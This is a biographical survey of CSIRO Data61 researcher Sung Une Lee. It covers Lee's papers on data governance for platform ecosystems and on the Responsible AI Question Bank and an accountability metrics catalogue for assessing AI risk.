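# Sung Une Lee: responsible-AI researcher at CSIRO's Data61

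## Career, role at CSIRO and colleagues

Sung Une Lee, who also works under the name Sunny Lee, is a researcher in Australia who studies how organisations should govern data and artificial intelligence. Lee was at Data61 by January 2018 and was still affiliated with it in January 2026. Data61 is the data and digital research arm of the Commonwealth Scientific and Industrial Research Organisation (CSIRO), Australia's national science agency. Lee's first papers were about online platforms such as Facebook and Uber, and the rights that platform owners and users should have over the data users supply. From 2023 Lee led papers on the risks of AI systems, including a bank of questions for assessing those risks and a framework that investors can use to judge how a company manages its AI.

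Little else about Lee is public. The evidence for Lee's career is mostly author lists, conference pages and one project team list, and it does not cover some years.

Lee signs research papers as Sung Une Lee but appears as Sunny Lee in a 2024 investor report and in the online repository of Deakin University in Victoria. A profile titled *Sung Une (Sunny) Lee*, on a website shared by many software engineering conferences, lists Data61 as the affiliation and links to a CSIRO staff page filed under "sunny-lee". A search for only one name will miss part of the work. Lee's ORCID, a number that identifies a researcher however a paper spells the name, is a safer search term. The bibliographic profile *Sung Une Lee* gives it as 0000-0002-8291-9082.

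### Responsible AI and Australia's AI Ethics Principles

Responsible AI is the practice of building and using AI systems so that people and society benefit and the risk of bad consequences stays low. The definition comes from a 2023 textbook by four researchers at Data61. Alphinity and CSIRO's *The intersection of Responsible AI and ESG* (2024), the investor report on which Lee worked, uses the same definition. (Alphinity is an investment manager; ESG stands for the environmental, social and governance factors that investors weigh alongside financial results.)

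Australian researchers usually use the AI Ethics Principles to decide what counts as a benefit or a bad consequence. The Australian Government endorsed these eight voluntary principles in 2019, and according to CSIRO's *Responsible AI*, the agency developed them jointly with the government. Under the principles, an AI system should serve human, social and environmental wellbeing, respect human-centred values such as people's diversity and autonomy, and be fair. It should also protect privacy, keep data secure, and work reliably and safely. People should be able to find out when AI affects them (transparency and explainability) and challenge what it does to them (contestability), and someone must answer for the system (accountability).

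Few people would dispute these eight principles, but a developer can accept them all and still not know how to apply them. Jon Whittle, then Data61's director, made a similar point in May 2022 in *Meet our responsible AI science leaders* (Donnellan, 2022), which introduced the people running Data61's responsible AI project. He said the next major challenge was to turn high-level principles into practice, which would take new training, tools and guidelines. Qinghua Lu, who led one of the project's teams, described a tool that would identify the ethical risk factors in using an AI system and rate how likely each was and how serious its consequences would be. The article introduced seven leaders, and Lee was not among them. The programme that Lee's AI papers belong to was therefore under way a year before the first of them came out.

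### Posts and papers, 2017 to 2026

Lee's publication record starts in 2017 with *Data Governance for Platform Ecosystems*, a conference paper written with Liming Zhu and Ross Jeffery, who also co-authored Lee's platform papers of the next two years. *Designing Data Governance in Platform Ecosystems*, from January 2018, lists all three at both Data61 and the University of New South Wales (UNSW) in Sydney. A book chapter from the same year, *A Data Governance Framework for Platform Ecosystem Process Management*, gives their affiliations as Data61's Architecture and Analytics Platforms Group and UNSW's School of Computer Science and Engineering. Lee had thus worked at Data61 at least five years before publishing on AI risk.

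Lee may have been writing a doctoral thesis at UNSW. Lee listed an affiliation there and published a run of papers on a single subject as the junior author alongside two established ones, which would fit a doctorate. But the affiliation alone doesn't show that Lee was a student there or graduated, because Zhu listed the same school and already had a doctorate. No thesis title, year or supervisor is on record, and neither is an earlier degree.

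Lee's earlier employment is almost as poorly documented. The January 2018 paper, for which Lee and colleagues studied two working platforms without naming them, contains one clue. One of its three authors had previously worked with the first platform and supplied the account of its business. The paper refers to this author only as "she", which points to Lee, since Zhu and Jeffery are men. There is no record of what the work was or when it took place.

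The January 2019 conference paper *Data Governance Decisions for Platform Ecosystems*, by Lee, Zhu and Jeffery, again lists their affiliations as Data61 and UNSW. Deakin University's repository has an entry for the same paper, dated August 2021, that gives the first author's name as "Sunny Lee". Universities fill such repositories mainly with work by their own people, so it is a reasonable guess that Lee held a post at Deakin around 2021, but the entry mentions no post and the paper lists no Deakin affiliation. If Lee did move to Deakin, Lee had returned to CSIRO by May 2023, when Data61 next appears beside Lee's name.

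One paper falls inside this gap, and it is not about governance. *An experimental comparison of clone detection techniques using Java Bytecode* (Schneider and Lee, 2022), presented at a software engineering conference in December 2022, tests ways to find code clones, the duplicated passages that programmers create by copying and pasting and that make software harder to maintain. Most detection tools compare the source code that people write. Schneider and Lee instead used several measures of similarity to compare bytecode, the lower-level instructions into which a Java program is translated before it runs. Sequences of instructions were effective for finding identical clones. The best measure was normalised edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one sequence into another and adjusts for length. The paper shows that Lee's training, whatever its details, extends to the technical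 side of software.

Lee's first AI paper on record, *QB4AIRA* (Lee, Perera and colleagues, 2023), appeared in May 2023 and presented a question bank for AI risk assessment. Lee was first author, and all eight authors were at Data61. Lee was also local chair of a conference on software processes that year. In August 2024 the same eight people published a fuller version, *Responsible AI Question Bank* (Lee, Perera and colleagues, 2024), again with Lee as first author.

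Lee's only known job title comes from a 2024 investor report by Alphinity and CSIRO, which lists "Sunny Lee, AI Governance and Architecture Lead" at CSIRO's Data61 among the project team. It is unclear how many people, if any, Lee led. No later source repeats the title, so it is confirmed only for 2024.

The bibliographic profile *Sung Une Lee* lists at least 21 papers between 2017 and 2025, with the most recent covering a wider range of topics. A June 2025 paper covers putting software security requirements into practice, and an October 2025 paper covers a security checklist for the software supply chains of critical infrastructure. *MARIA*, also from October, covers assessing an AI system's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what was there before, when there is no set of correct answers to check the system against. The investor framework appeared in the journal *AI and Ethics* the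 same month. The question bank appeared in 2026 in *ACM Computing Surveys*, a leading journal for reviews of computing research.

The conference profile *Sung Une (Sunny) Lee* listed Lee at Data61 on 16 January 2026, which is the latest dated evidence of where Lee works. It also lists Lee on the 2026 programme committees, which choose the papers, for two workshops. RAIE covers responsible AI engineering, and Lee also served on its committee in 2024 and 2025. AGENT covers the engineering of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence.

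### Lee's place in CSIRO

Data61 was formed by merging CSIRO's Digital Productivity team with National ICT Australia (NICTA), a separate research body, according to Zhu's UNSW profile. The author biographies that InformIT, a technical bookseller, published with the responsible AI textbook put Data61 at about 850 staff and affiliates. Zhu ran one of its four research programmes, Software and Computational Systems, which had more than 200 people. The programme included the Software Systems research group, and CSIRO's *Software Systems* (2020) still described the group's work as creating sound and efficient software.

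Five years later responsible AI took up much of the group's time. In August 2025 Lu, in *Software Systems Research Group*, described a staff of about 40 full-time scientists and engineers in five teams:

- Software Engineering for AI
- Applied AI Systems
- Trustworthy Processes
- Architecture and Analytics Platform
- AI Diversity and Inclusion

Lu listed the question bank among the group's methods and the work with Alphinity among its industry projects. The group's list of research topics also included "marginal risks" and "supply chain risks", the subjects of two of Lee's papers that October. Lee therefore probably belonged to this group.

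Lee's team is harder to identify. It may be Architecture and Analytics Platform, because that name closely matches the name of Lee's 2018 group and the 2024 title includes the word "architecture". It may instead be Software Engineering for AI, where two of Lee's co-authors worked. Lu led that team in 2022, and Yue Liu, who worked on both versions of the question bank, was a research engineer in it, according to the conference profile *Yue Liu*. Lee gave only "Data61, CSIRO" as an affiliation on the question bank papers. "Responsible AI Engineering", which may appear next to Lee's name, is the title of the RAIE workshop, not the name of any of the five teams.

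CSIRO has since reorganised, and its work on AI and software now belongs to a Technology Research Unit, which CSIRO says also covers robotics, cybersecurity, quantum technologies and advanced manufacturing. Software and Computational Systems is part of that unit and has kept its name, with Zhu as research director. Lee's last dated affiliation uses the name Data61, and there is no record of whether Lee holds a post in the new unit.

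### Colleagues

Zhu is Lee's longest-standing collaborator and co-authored both the first platform paper in 2017 and the question bank in 2026. According to the CSIRO staff page *Dr Liming Zhu*, Zhu worked at NICTA from 2006 to 2015, then spent a decade as research director at Data61 before heading it in 2025–2026. Zhu received a doctorate from UNSW in 2007 and is a conjoint professor there, an academic title for someone whose main job is elsewhere. The combination of Data61 and UNSW on Lee's early papers therefore matches Zhu's own affiliations. Zhu also represents Australia on the expert advisory panel of the *International AI Safety Report*.

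Qinghua Lu has been Lee's closest senior colleague during Lee's years working on AI. Lu led the Software Engineering for AI team in 2022, was "Responsible AI Science Team Leader" on the project with Alphinity, and by August 2025 headed the Software Systems group, which Xiwei Xu had previously headed. Lu co-wrote both versions of the question bank and the investor framework with Lee. They are also connected through Lee's committee work, as Lu chairs the steering committee of RAIE and helps to organise AGENT. Outside CSIRO, Lu is the only member from Australia on the United Nations' 40-person scientific panel on AI and leads its working group on security, systems and environmental implications, according to CSIRO's *Dr Qinghua Lu*.

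Harsha Perera is listed directly after Lee on the question bank papers of 2023 and 2024 and on the academic paper about the investor framework. In computing, the people who did most of the work are usually listed first, so Perera was probably Lee's main collaborator on all three papers. Alphinity and CSIRO listed Perera in 2024 as a postdoctoral researcher at Data61. Perera's current position is unknown.

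Boming Xia worked on the question bank, which Lee led. Xia was also first author of *Towards a Responsible AI Metrics Catalogue* (2024), a collection of measures for AI accountability on which Lee was fourth of six authors. The investor framework later drew on both the catalogue and the question bank, among other sources. Xia has since left Data61 for the University of Adelaide, whose staff page *Mr Boming Xia* describes him as a postdoctoral fellow at the Responsible AI Research Centre. Lu lists the centre among the Software Systems group's government projects, and Zhu is on the centre's leadership team.

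## Early research on data governance for online platforms

Data governance determines who may decide about data, who may use it and who answers for it. This is fairly simple in an ordinary company, which gathers data for its own purposes and whose managers can direct the employees who handle it. It is harder in a platform ecosystem, meaning a business such as Facebook or Uber together with the users, sellers and developers around it. Much of the data comes from outsiders whom the platform's owner cannot command, and several parties may have a claim to the same item. On YouTube, for example, one group supplies videos, another watches them, and YouTube records what both groups do.

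Platform owners also depend on outside contributors. A platform becomes more useful as more people join it (a network effect), so an owner who drives contributors away can lose the business. When Lee and colleagues began publishing on the subject in 2017, they found no data governance model designed for platforms. Lee, Zhu and Jeffery tried to develop one over four conference papers.

### Seven factors, four platforms and 19 models

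The 2017 paper, for the Pacific Asia Conference on Information Systems (PACIS), started from a search that produced 231 publications, of which Lee and colleagues read 57 in full. They looked for aspects of data governance that would address known problems of platforms, such as unclear ownership, and arrived at seven factors. Under the names that the team used in later papers, these are:

- Data ownership and access: who owns each kind of data and who may use it.
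- Regulatory environment: the laws and court cases that affect ownership and use.
- Contribution measurement: how much value a user's data adds.
- Data use case: the purposes for which the platform uses data.
- Conformance: audits of whether people follow the rules.
- Monitoring: checks on who is using the data, including reports from users.
- Data provenance: a record of where data came from and what happened to it.

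The team then read the public terms and privacy policies of Facebook, YouTube, eBay and Uber and scored them on seven practices under these factors. "Partly" in the table below means that a company covered only some kinds of data, for example by stating who owns uploaded content but not logs or purchase histories.

| Practice | Facebook | YouTube | eBay | Uber |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Define who owns data | Partly | Partly | No | Partly |
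| Define who may access data | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Reward contributors | No | No | No | No |
| List the kinds of data collected | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Explain the use of each kind | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Let users monitor the use of their data | No | No | No | No |
| Let users trace their data's history | No | No | No | No |

All four companies were open about what data they collected, and Facebook listed about 70 categories. They were much vaguer about what happened to it afterwards, and none gave users a way to find out who had used their data.

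These scores show what the companies told users in 2017, which may differ from what they did. YouTube had been sharing advertising revenue with some video makers since 2007, so its "No" for rewarding contributors reflects which documents were chosen more than how the company did business. One author also did all the scoring, a weakness the team acknowledged.

Finally, the team checked 19 existing governance models against the seven factors. The models included COBIT, a widely used framework for managing company IT, as well as IBM's data governance model and academic studies of platforms. None covered contribution measurement, and only three dealt with provenance. Platform researchers had written mostly about how owners can control users' behaviour. Lee and colleagues concluded that existing work lacked ways to make the path of data visible, measure what users contribute, and add contributors'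 access rights to the usual charts of who is responsible for what.

The gaps are real, but they result partly from the study's method. The company frameworks were not designed for governing platforms. The team also drew six of its factors from the literature and industry frameworks, then added the seventh, contribution measurement, separately, so its absence from all 19 models is unsurprising. A gap in a framework also does not prove that platforms suffer from it.

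### Central or shared control

The seven factors don't specify who should govern. In the January 2018 paper, for the Hawaii International Conference on System Sciences (HICSS), Lee and colleagues compared central control, where the platform owner decides everything, with shared control, where users take over part of the work. Central control makes it easier to steer users and keep quality and security high, but it takes more resources, slows growth and leaves users uninformed. Sharing control builds trust and attracts users, but it slows decisions, weakens security and leaves less power to change course.

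The choice between them rests on contingency theory, the view that the best way to run an organisation depends on its circumstances. Weber and colleagues applied the theory to company data governance in 2009. Lee's team adapted their model to platforms and tried the resulting seven factors on two cases. Platform A is a government-backed, non-profit portal where companies and developers share software documents and know-how. Platform B was a prototype registry where dataset owners could charge analysts for using their data.

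| Contingency factor | Favours central control | Favours shared control | Platform A | Platform B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy | Quality | Growth or profit | Central | Shared |
| Multi-homing (freedom to use rival platforms too) | Restricted | Allowed | Central | Shared |
| Market regulation | Heavy | Light | Shared | Shared |
| Governance configuration | Formal authority | Trust and informal norms | Central | Shared |
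| Market structure | Monopoly | Strong competition | Central | Mixed |
| Openness | Closed | Open | Central | Shared |
| Maturity | Established | New | Shared | Shared |

Platform A therefore leans towards central control on five of the seven factors, and Platform B towards shared control on six. This count is weaker evidence than it looks, because the factors overlap and one of them, "governance configuration", describes how centrally the owner already runs the platform, so it can hardly also be a reason for doing so. Lee, Zhu and Jeffery (2017) observed in *Design Choices for Data Governance in Platform Ecosystems*, a preprint with an earlier version of the model, that Platform A's concern for quality had led directly to its formal controls and closed access. Three of its five "central" entries therefore reflect the same concern. They also compared the choice to a slider that an owner can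 set anywhere between the two extremes after weighing the factors, but gave no method for setting the weights.

Neither case could show that a platform does better when its governance fits its circumstances. Platform A was still struggling to grow four years after its launch, even though the law required government-funded software projects to register their results there. Central control may have held it back, or it might have struggled under any arrangement. Platform B had not yet opened. The evidence on A came from documents, its website and one author's experience working with it, and the evidence on B came from documents and interviews with two team members. Both interviewees found the factors useful, though one wanted the model to distinguish people who provide data from people who consume it. Lee and colleagues wrote that the cases were not enough to validate their models.

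The paper also contains a design for sharing control. The owner still defines ownership, follows the law and decides what the data is for, while users help to measure contributions, audit, monitor and trace. The system has a closed part for the raw data and an open part for metadata, meaning descriptions of the data. It works as follows:

1. The owner sets the rules on ownership, contribution and permitted uses.
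2. A user uploads data. The raw data goes into the closed part and a description into the open part.
3. Another user finds the description and requests the data.
4. Groups of users check the request against the ownership and access records.
5. If the request passes, the closed part releases the data.
6. The platform owner rewards the contributor, who can trace every use.

Lee and colleagues proposed to run the open part on a blockchain, a ledger shared across many computers so that no single party can secretly rewrite it. The ledger would store a hash of the raw data, a short code computed from the data that no longer matches if anyone alters them. This would protect the record even from the platform's owner. It would not show what recipients do with copies outside the platform, where some of the worst misuse occurs. Platform B used a similar design and had other limits. It could not divide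 credit for data derived from several owners' contributions, and its automatic permission check worked only on tables, not on video, audio or text.

### A framework that follows the data

Later in 2018, in a paper for the BPM Forum, part of a conference on business process management, Lee and colleagues combined these elements into one framework. A company using it first establishes whether people uploaded the data, machines generated it or transactions produced it, whether it identifies anyone, and whether anyone owns it. The company has to keep checking whether the data identifies anyone, because data that looks anonymous can become identifying. In 2006, AOL published users' search logs without directly identifying information, but because it had grouped the searches by user, outsiders could soon work out who some users were.

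Next, the company names its decision makers. A data committee sets policy, and data managers carry it out. The framework also gives a role to the data owner, who contributed the data, and to the data subject, whom the data is about. The owner and the subject can be different people. In the paper's example, a doctor or hospital writes a medical record and owns it, while the patient is its subject. The patient cannot claim ownership but should have access to the record and a say in its use.

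The seven factors from 2017 then become the areas in which these people make decisions. Four principles guide them: serve the platform's goals, meet the needs of all parties, cover all types of data, and adapt to the platform's circumstances. The last and newest part of the framework is a set of "due processes", checks that follow the data through its life:

1. At collection, the company classifies the data and links it to permitted uses.
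2. In storage, it tests whether the data identifies anyone, determines the owner, informs owner and subject, and starts a provenance record.
3. Before using data for research or new products, it checks that the use is legal and on the permitted list. If data will leave the platform, it also checks whether the data is open and what the platform's policies allow.
4. When other users consume the data, it applies similar checks and, under shared control, lets users audit them.
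5. When a user withdraws data, it deletes what it can. If shared or derived copies remain, the data subject keeps the right to know how others use them.

Step 3 responds to an incident in 2008, when researchers released a dataset of Facebook profiles. Lee and colleagues blamed the lack of a review before the export. That is plausible, but while hindsight can help identify where a review belonged, it can't establish whether Facebook would have heeded one. No platform had tried the framework. Instead, the team repeated its comparison of the framework with 19 existing works, updating one standard, and found that none covered everything in the framework. This was to be expected, since the criteria came from the framework.

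### Four decisions applied to a photo

By the time of the fourth paper, for HICSS in January 2019, the Cambridge Analytica scandal had made the subject front-page news: the press had reported that outsiders obtained some 50 million Facebook profiles without permission. Lee and colleagues now reduced the seven areas to four main decisions, with conformance, monitoring and provenance in support:

- Regulatory environment: which laws, standards and policies apply, and how do they affect the use of data?
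- Data ownership and access: who owns the data and who uses it?
- Data use case: what does the platform collect, what for, and how can it use the data without losing control?
- Contribution measurement: what is the data worth to the business, and what reward do contributors need?

Suppose a user takes a photo of a friend and uploads it to a social network. The user, the friend and the platform all have an interest in the photo, and an advertiser might too.

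The regulatory decision covers copyright, under the Berne Convention, and privacy law, because the photo shows an identifiable person. Ownership in the team's decision model depends on whether the data is creative, whether it is original or derived, whether the platform has invested in managing it, and whether it came from outside. A user's new photo is creative, original and external, so the user owns it.

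The photo also generates other data, for which the user's roles differ. Lee and colleagues use a matrix to show who contributes, owns and may access each type. In their example, the user contributes, owns and may access the photo. The user also contributes records of service use, which they may see but do not own, and location data, which they neither own nor may see. The matrix illustrates a method and is not a guide to the law. Since May 2018, the European Union's data protection regulation has given people a right to a copy of their personal data, including location data, regardless of who owns it.

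The friend is a data subject, with a claim to notice, consent and access but not to ownership. The ownership model helps little if the friend objects to the photo, because it covers only whether the platform or its users own the data. It would help just as little if the uploader had copied the picture from another user.

The use-case decision determines whether the platform may only display the photo or may also put it in an advertisement. If advertising is not on the list of permitted uses for photos, monitoring should detect any advertisement that uses one. The platform then sets the reward by measuring the user's contribution, perhaps by counting views and likes. The reward might be money, reputation or exposure. If someone combines the photo with other people's work, the provenance record shows who deserves a share.

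Lee and colleagues had noted Facebook's policy that information others had shared about a user was not part of that user's account and would remain after the account was deleted. So a photo of a friend stays on the network even if the friend leaves. If the uploader leaves, other people may still have copies, and under the framework the friend should still be able to find out how people use them.

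### The case study and its limits

To test the four decisions, Lee and colleagues returned to Platform A, which by then held about 3,300 software assets. They studied its policies and website and interviewed former and current managers by telephone. The results cover 12 practices, although the description of the method mentions 13. The platform fully carried out two, both on contribution. It counted views, likes and votes, and it rewarded contributors with a place in a ranking. It partly carried out eight others, often because it had considered personal information and uploaded content but not system data. It had no model for deciding ownership and did not monitor how people used data.

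Some users had recently asked to see who had viewed or downloaded their content, and the platform could not respond because nobody had defined contributors' rights to that data. The ownership and access decision is meant to settle such questions. The platform's governing body also accepted that the lack of monitoring was a hazard it had not previously recognised. This is reasonable evidence that the decisions work as a checklist that can uncover problems managers have missed.

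The case study does not show that a platform which adopts the framework will suffer less misuse or earn more trust. Testing this would require several platforms and a record of complaints or breaches before and after adoption. Platform A was also an easy case because it neither sold data nor used it for advertising, so it lacked the conflicts that had prompted the research. Lee and colleagues acknowledged the problems of relying on a single case and a single assessor with past ties to the platform, and planned to study several platforms next.

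Later researchers have treated the papers as a starting point. Lis and Otto, in *Towards a Taxonomy of Ecosystem Data Governance* (2021), cited the 2017 paper among the first attempts to extend data governance to platforms, but noted that most such work concentrates on one dominant actor. This criticism applies to Lee's papers, in which the platform owner decides even how much control to share. Scholz, Wieland and Schäffer, in *Towards a Framework for Enterprise & Platform Ecosystem Data Governance* (2022), kept the distinction between companies and platforms and added 24 platform factors to a company framework. Kazemargi and Ceci, in *Data Governance for Creating Value in Data Ecosystems* (2025), cited the 2017 paper on the need to serve parties with different interests, but found that existing frameworks still did not fully handle the complexity of such arrangements.

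Lee's later work on AI uses a similar method. The question bank also began with a synthesis of existing frameworks, this time for AI risk, and turns broad principles into questions that someone in an organisation must answer. Lee and colleagues were already moving towards this approach in 2018, when they ended the BPM Forum paper with a plan to identify governance questions that current frameworks could not answer. The connection is inferred from the similarity of the methods; Lee does not draw it.

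## The question bank for AI risk assessment

By early 2023, governments and large companies had published plenty of their own guidance on checking AI systems for ethical risks. Lee and colleagues found that none of it was both broad and well connected to the rest. One question bank, by Liao and others, covered only transparency and explainability. The US Department of Energy's AI risk playbook was much broader but was not connected to other standards.

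An AI risk assessment is a structured check of what harm a system could cause, how likely the harm is and what is being done about it. A question bank is an organised set of questions from which the assessor picks those that suit the system. Lee and colleagues released one such bank, QB4AIRA, in May 2023. They built it mostly by choosing, merging and ranking questions that others had already written.

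### From 382 questions to 293

The team started from a survey of existing frameworks by Xia, Lu and five colleagues, of whom Lee was not one. They chose five frameworks that were known worldwide, contained actual questions and represented different regions and a leading company:

- the EU's Assessment List for Trustworthy AI
- Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment
- the AI Assurance Framework of New South Wales
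- Microsoft's Responsible AI Impact Assessment Guide
- the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST)

These supplied 382 questions. Lee and colleagues gave each one an internal number that records its source, then refined them over several rounds to 293. They sorted the questions under Australia's eight AI Ethics Principles, which they chose because similar principles exist around the world. Next they used concept mapping, a technique for grouping related statements, to find common themes. Finally they assigned each question to level 1, 2 or 3 based on its importance and detail.

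The result is a hierarchy. Each principle contains categories, most categories contain sub-categories, and the questions come below these.

| Principle | Categories | Sub-categories | Questions | Source frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing | 5 | 12 | 71 | 5 |
| Human-centred values | 3 | 5 | 19 | 4 |
| Fairness | 3 | 5 | 38 | 5 |
| Privacy and security | 4 | 7 | 46 | 5 |
| Reliability and safety | 5 | 15 | 49 | 4 |
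| Transparency and explainability | 4 | 7 | 30 | 5 |
| Contestability | 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Accountability | 5 | 13 | 36 | 5 |
| Total | 31 | 68 | 293 | |

Lee and colleagues suggested that a theme with many questions carries more potential risks, and that a theme found in several frameworks deserves more attention. Agreement between frameworks is a fair guide to what deserves attention, although their writers may have borrowed from one another. The number of questions depends on how finely those writers divided a subject, so it is a poor guide to risk. Contestability has only four questions, yet someone wrongly refused benefits by an algorithm may need a way to appeal more than anything else in the bank.

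The EU list seems to have had the most influence. It supplied 14 of the paper's 21 sample questions, though these come from only three of the eight principles.

### One principle, three levels

Transparency and explainability has four categories, including traceability (whether anyone can reconstruct what the system did), explainability and communication with users. Lee and colleagues used questions about explainability to show how the levels differ.

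| Level | Meant for | Question | What a "no" suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Executives | "Does the outcome result in something that all users can understand?" | Some users will get results they cannot make sense of |
| 2 | Senior managers | "Do you design the AI system with interpretability in mind from the start?" | Nobody planned for explanations, and adding them later may be hard |
| 3 | Developers and other practitioners | Did the team look for "the simplest and most interpretable model possible"? | The team may have picked a complex model without checking whether a simpler one would do |

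A lender's AI system might turn down loan applicants for reasons they cannot follow. The "no" at level 1 alerts an executive to the problem without explaining it. The "no" at level 3 gives the developers a specific task, which is to build a simpler model and compare its accuracy with that of the current one. The lender can switch if the simpler model is almost as accurate, but if it is much less accurate, the lender has to weigh accuracy against clarity. The accountability part of the question bank includes questions on how an organisation decides such trade-offs and whether it records the decision.

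Answers can differ between levels. A team that looks hard for an interpretable model but finds none that works may answer "yes" at level 3 and "no" at level 1.

An assessor also cannot simply count the "no" answers. Most of the sample questions from the EU list ask about a safeguard, so "no" is the warning sign. But "yes" is the warning sign for one of Microsoft's questions, which asks whether law or company policy restricts any use of the system. Some questions from New South Wales and NIST ask for the extent of a risk, such as the risk from incomplete documentation, and have no yes-or-no answer. The team kept these differences when it refined the questions.

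### Choosing what to ask

Nobody is likely to put all 293 questions to one project. Lee and colleagues therefore arranged the bank as a decision tree, which an assessor works through one branch at a time:

1. Choose the principles that apply to the system.
2. Go to the first category and ask its level 1 question.
3. Decide whether to work through the remaining questions in the category or move on.
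4. Continue until the chosen categories, or all of them, are done.

The bank has one top-level question for each of its 31 categories, so the shortest complete assessment uses about a tenth of the questions. This makes the work manageable and lets executives address the broad risks before specialists examine the details.

It also makes the top-level answers very important. The executives who give them often know less about the system than its developers do. If an executive wrongly says that users can understand the results, the assessor may move on and never reach the question that would have exposed the mistake. Lee and colleagues set no rule for step 3. A cautious assessor could put some level 3 questions to the developers even after a reassuring answer from an executive.

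### Trials on eight research projects and a chatbot

The team first tried the bank in January and February 2023 on eight AI projects at a national research organisation, presumably CSIRO. One project was building a design tool and another was using AI to discover drugs. In each session an assessor interviewed one to four people for about 90 minutes, with one or two observers present. The assessor worked from a risk register, a form for recording each risk and its causes, with interview questions drawn mainly from QB4AIRA. The interviews can only have covered some of the bank's 293 questions, since asking them all would have left about 18 seconds for each.

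Some projects, including two that the paper labels PR4 and PR8, had high risks in privacy, reliability and transparency. Most projects had low risks in contestability, but this may be weak evidence about the projects, since the bank had only four questions on the subject and few outsiders have a decision to contest when research is at an early stage.

Participants found the questions useful for identifying risks but said that some did not fit their project's stage. For example, a team that has not yet built a system cannot describe how it monitors that system in use. The participants recommended sorting the questions by stage of development, and Lee and colleagues agreed to do so.

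The other trial involved the Smart Risk Assessment Tool, a prototype chatbot for questions about AI risk. Its developers had analysed several hundred AI incidents to build a knowledge graph, a network of linked facts, and used ChatGPT to write the answers. The chatbot included some of the bank's questions. Lee and colleagues met the developers to discuss how it could use the levels and the decision tree to choose questions for each user. They found that the bank had no metrics, so the chatbot could ask about a risk but not measure it. The trial showed that software can use the bank, but it did not test whether the chatbot's assessments were good.

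### The 2024 version and its successors

The August 2024 version, renamed the Responsible AI Question Bank, draws on seven frameworks but has 245 questions, 48 fewer than its predecessor. Respondents must now support each answer with evidence rather than just answer "yes". The answers to detailed questions together give a crude measure for the general question above them. If a general question has four detailed ones below it and a team can prove three, the simplest score would be three out of four. This score gives all four equal weight, although they may not be equally important. Measurement was not the main aim of this version, but Lee and colleagues used a case study to test and refine the approach.

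In an undated abstract, probably from the article published in *ACM Computing Surveys* in 2026, Lee and colleagues describe questions labelled by role and by stage of a system's life. The eight projects had asked for the labels by stage. According to the abstract, two case studies show that the bank reveals risks, helps prioritise effort and supports alignment with policy.

The abstract also mentions a mapping to leading frameworks and regulations, including the EU AI Act, which Lee and colleagues had planned to cover since 2023. The Act classifies AI systems from minimal to unacceptable risk and applies most of its duties to high-risk systems. A mapping can help a company find the questions relevant to a particular duty, but it cannot establish that the company complies. The company must first work out its system's risk class, and the original questions came from guidance that was not written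 to enforce the Act. A mapping also needs updating whenever the law changes.

Lee and colleagues published QB4AIRA in the magazine *IEEE Software* in May 2025. This was the earlier design, with five frameworks, although the seven-framework version had come out as a preprint nine months before.

The size of the bank is also uncertain. In August 2025 Lu gave its size as "300+ questions", which matches neither 293 nor 245. Lu's slides link to the 2023 paper, so the figure is most likely 293 rounded up. It could also refer to the 382 questions before merging, or to a larger, unpublished working collection. The published counts are safer to cite, each with its year.

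CSIRO's web page *Question Bank for Safe and Responsible AI Risk Assessment* offers an interactive version of the bank, in which users can filter questions by stage, risk category or evaluation method. The page also claims that the bank "ensures that no aspect of risk management is overlooked". No list can ensure this, because the bank can contain only risks already identified in its sources. The five frameworks behind the 2023 version appeared no later than early 2023, before AI agents were in wide use. By August 2025, a large part of Lu's account of the group's research was about engineering and evaluating agents.

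### A catalogue of metrics for accountability

The chatbot's developers had noticed a lack of metrics, which was a problem for the whole group. *Towards a Responsible AI Metrics Catalogue* (Xia, Lu and colleagues, 2023), which Lee co-authored, addressed it for one principle, accountability. The catalogue reviewed the same five organisations' frameworks, plus Singapore's AI Verify. It builds partly on Lee's earlier paper, which it cites for the quality of those frameworks.

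Xia and colleagues also searched the literature and kept 40 academic studies and 24 other documents. They divided accountability into three parts: responsibility (who answers for the system), auditability (whether others can check what happened) and redressability (what happens when the system does harm). One author sorted the material and three others reviewed the results.

The outcome was 11 "process metrics". Five concern the organisation: defined roles, a governance committee, a stated tolerance for risk, staff training and tests of staff competence. Four concern records and checks: the histories of the data, the model and the whole system, and audits. The last two are incident reporting and redundancy (built-in backups that take over when a part fails).

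The word "metrics" promises more than the catalogue delivers. Most of the 11 are practices that an organisation either has or lacks, so measuring them again comes down to "yes" or "no". The catalogue is more useful for its "product metrics", the documents and system features that a practice should leave behind. With these an assessor can check an answer from the question bank. The two papers do not pair their contents in this way, but several items fit together closely:

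| Question in the 2023 bank | Related practice in the catalogue | Evidence to request |
|---|---|---|
| Has the organisation set up ways to make the system auditable, such as tracing and logging what it does? | System provenance and logging | Provenance records, automatic logs |
| Can someone audit the system independently? | Auditing | Audit reports, compliance certificates |
| Can people obtain redress for harm? | Incident reporting and response | Incident records, a way for users to report problems |

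Documents can still mislead, since an employee can earn a course certificate without learning much. Xia and colleagues therefore listed competence separately from training, with exams and practical exercises to test it. They acknowledged that yes-or-no measures miss much of the complexity of AI systems and that nobody had yet validated the catalogue in practice, though user testing was under way.

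Lu mentions "100+ metrics" for AI risks in 2025 slides that link to this catalogue, which has 11 process metrics. The larger number may include the product metrics and metrics from later work on other principles, since Xia and colleagues planned to extend the catalogue beyond accountability.

### Answers, tests and outcomes

Both the bank and the catalogue depend heavily on what an organisation reports about itself. A project team may want its project to go ahead, or may wrongly believe that a safeguard works. Having a separate assessor, as in the 2023 trial, helps because the assessor can ask follow-up questions. Requiring evidence helps more. Sometimes nobody taking part in the assessment knows the answer. For example, a company that builds a product on another firm's model may not know how that firm chose the training data. Xia and colleagues called this the problem of "many more hands",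 because generative AI spreads responsibility over many contributors.

Running the system provides another kind of evidence. *An AI System Evaluation Framework for Advancing AI Safety* (2024) is sometimes listed alongside Lee's work, but it is by Boming Xia, Qinghua Lu, Liming Zhu and Zhenchang Xing. The framework defines common terms for evaluating AI, sets out what to evaluate in a system's parts and in the whole system, and assigns evaluations to stages of development and to the organisations involved. Its main argument is that testing a model is not enough. For example, a car's software may recognise objects well when parking, but the car is safe only if it can also steer precisely and avoid obstacles.

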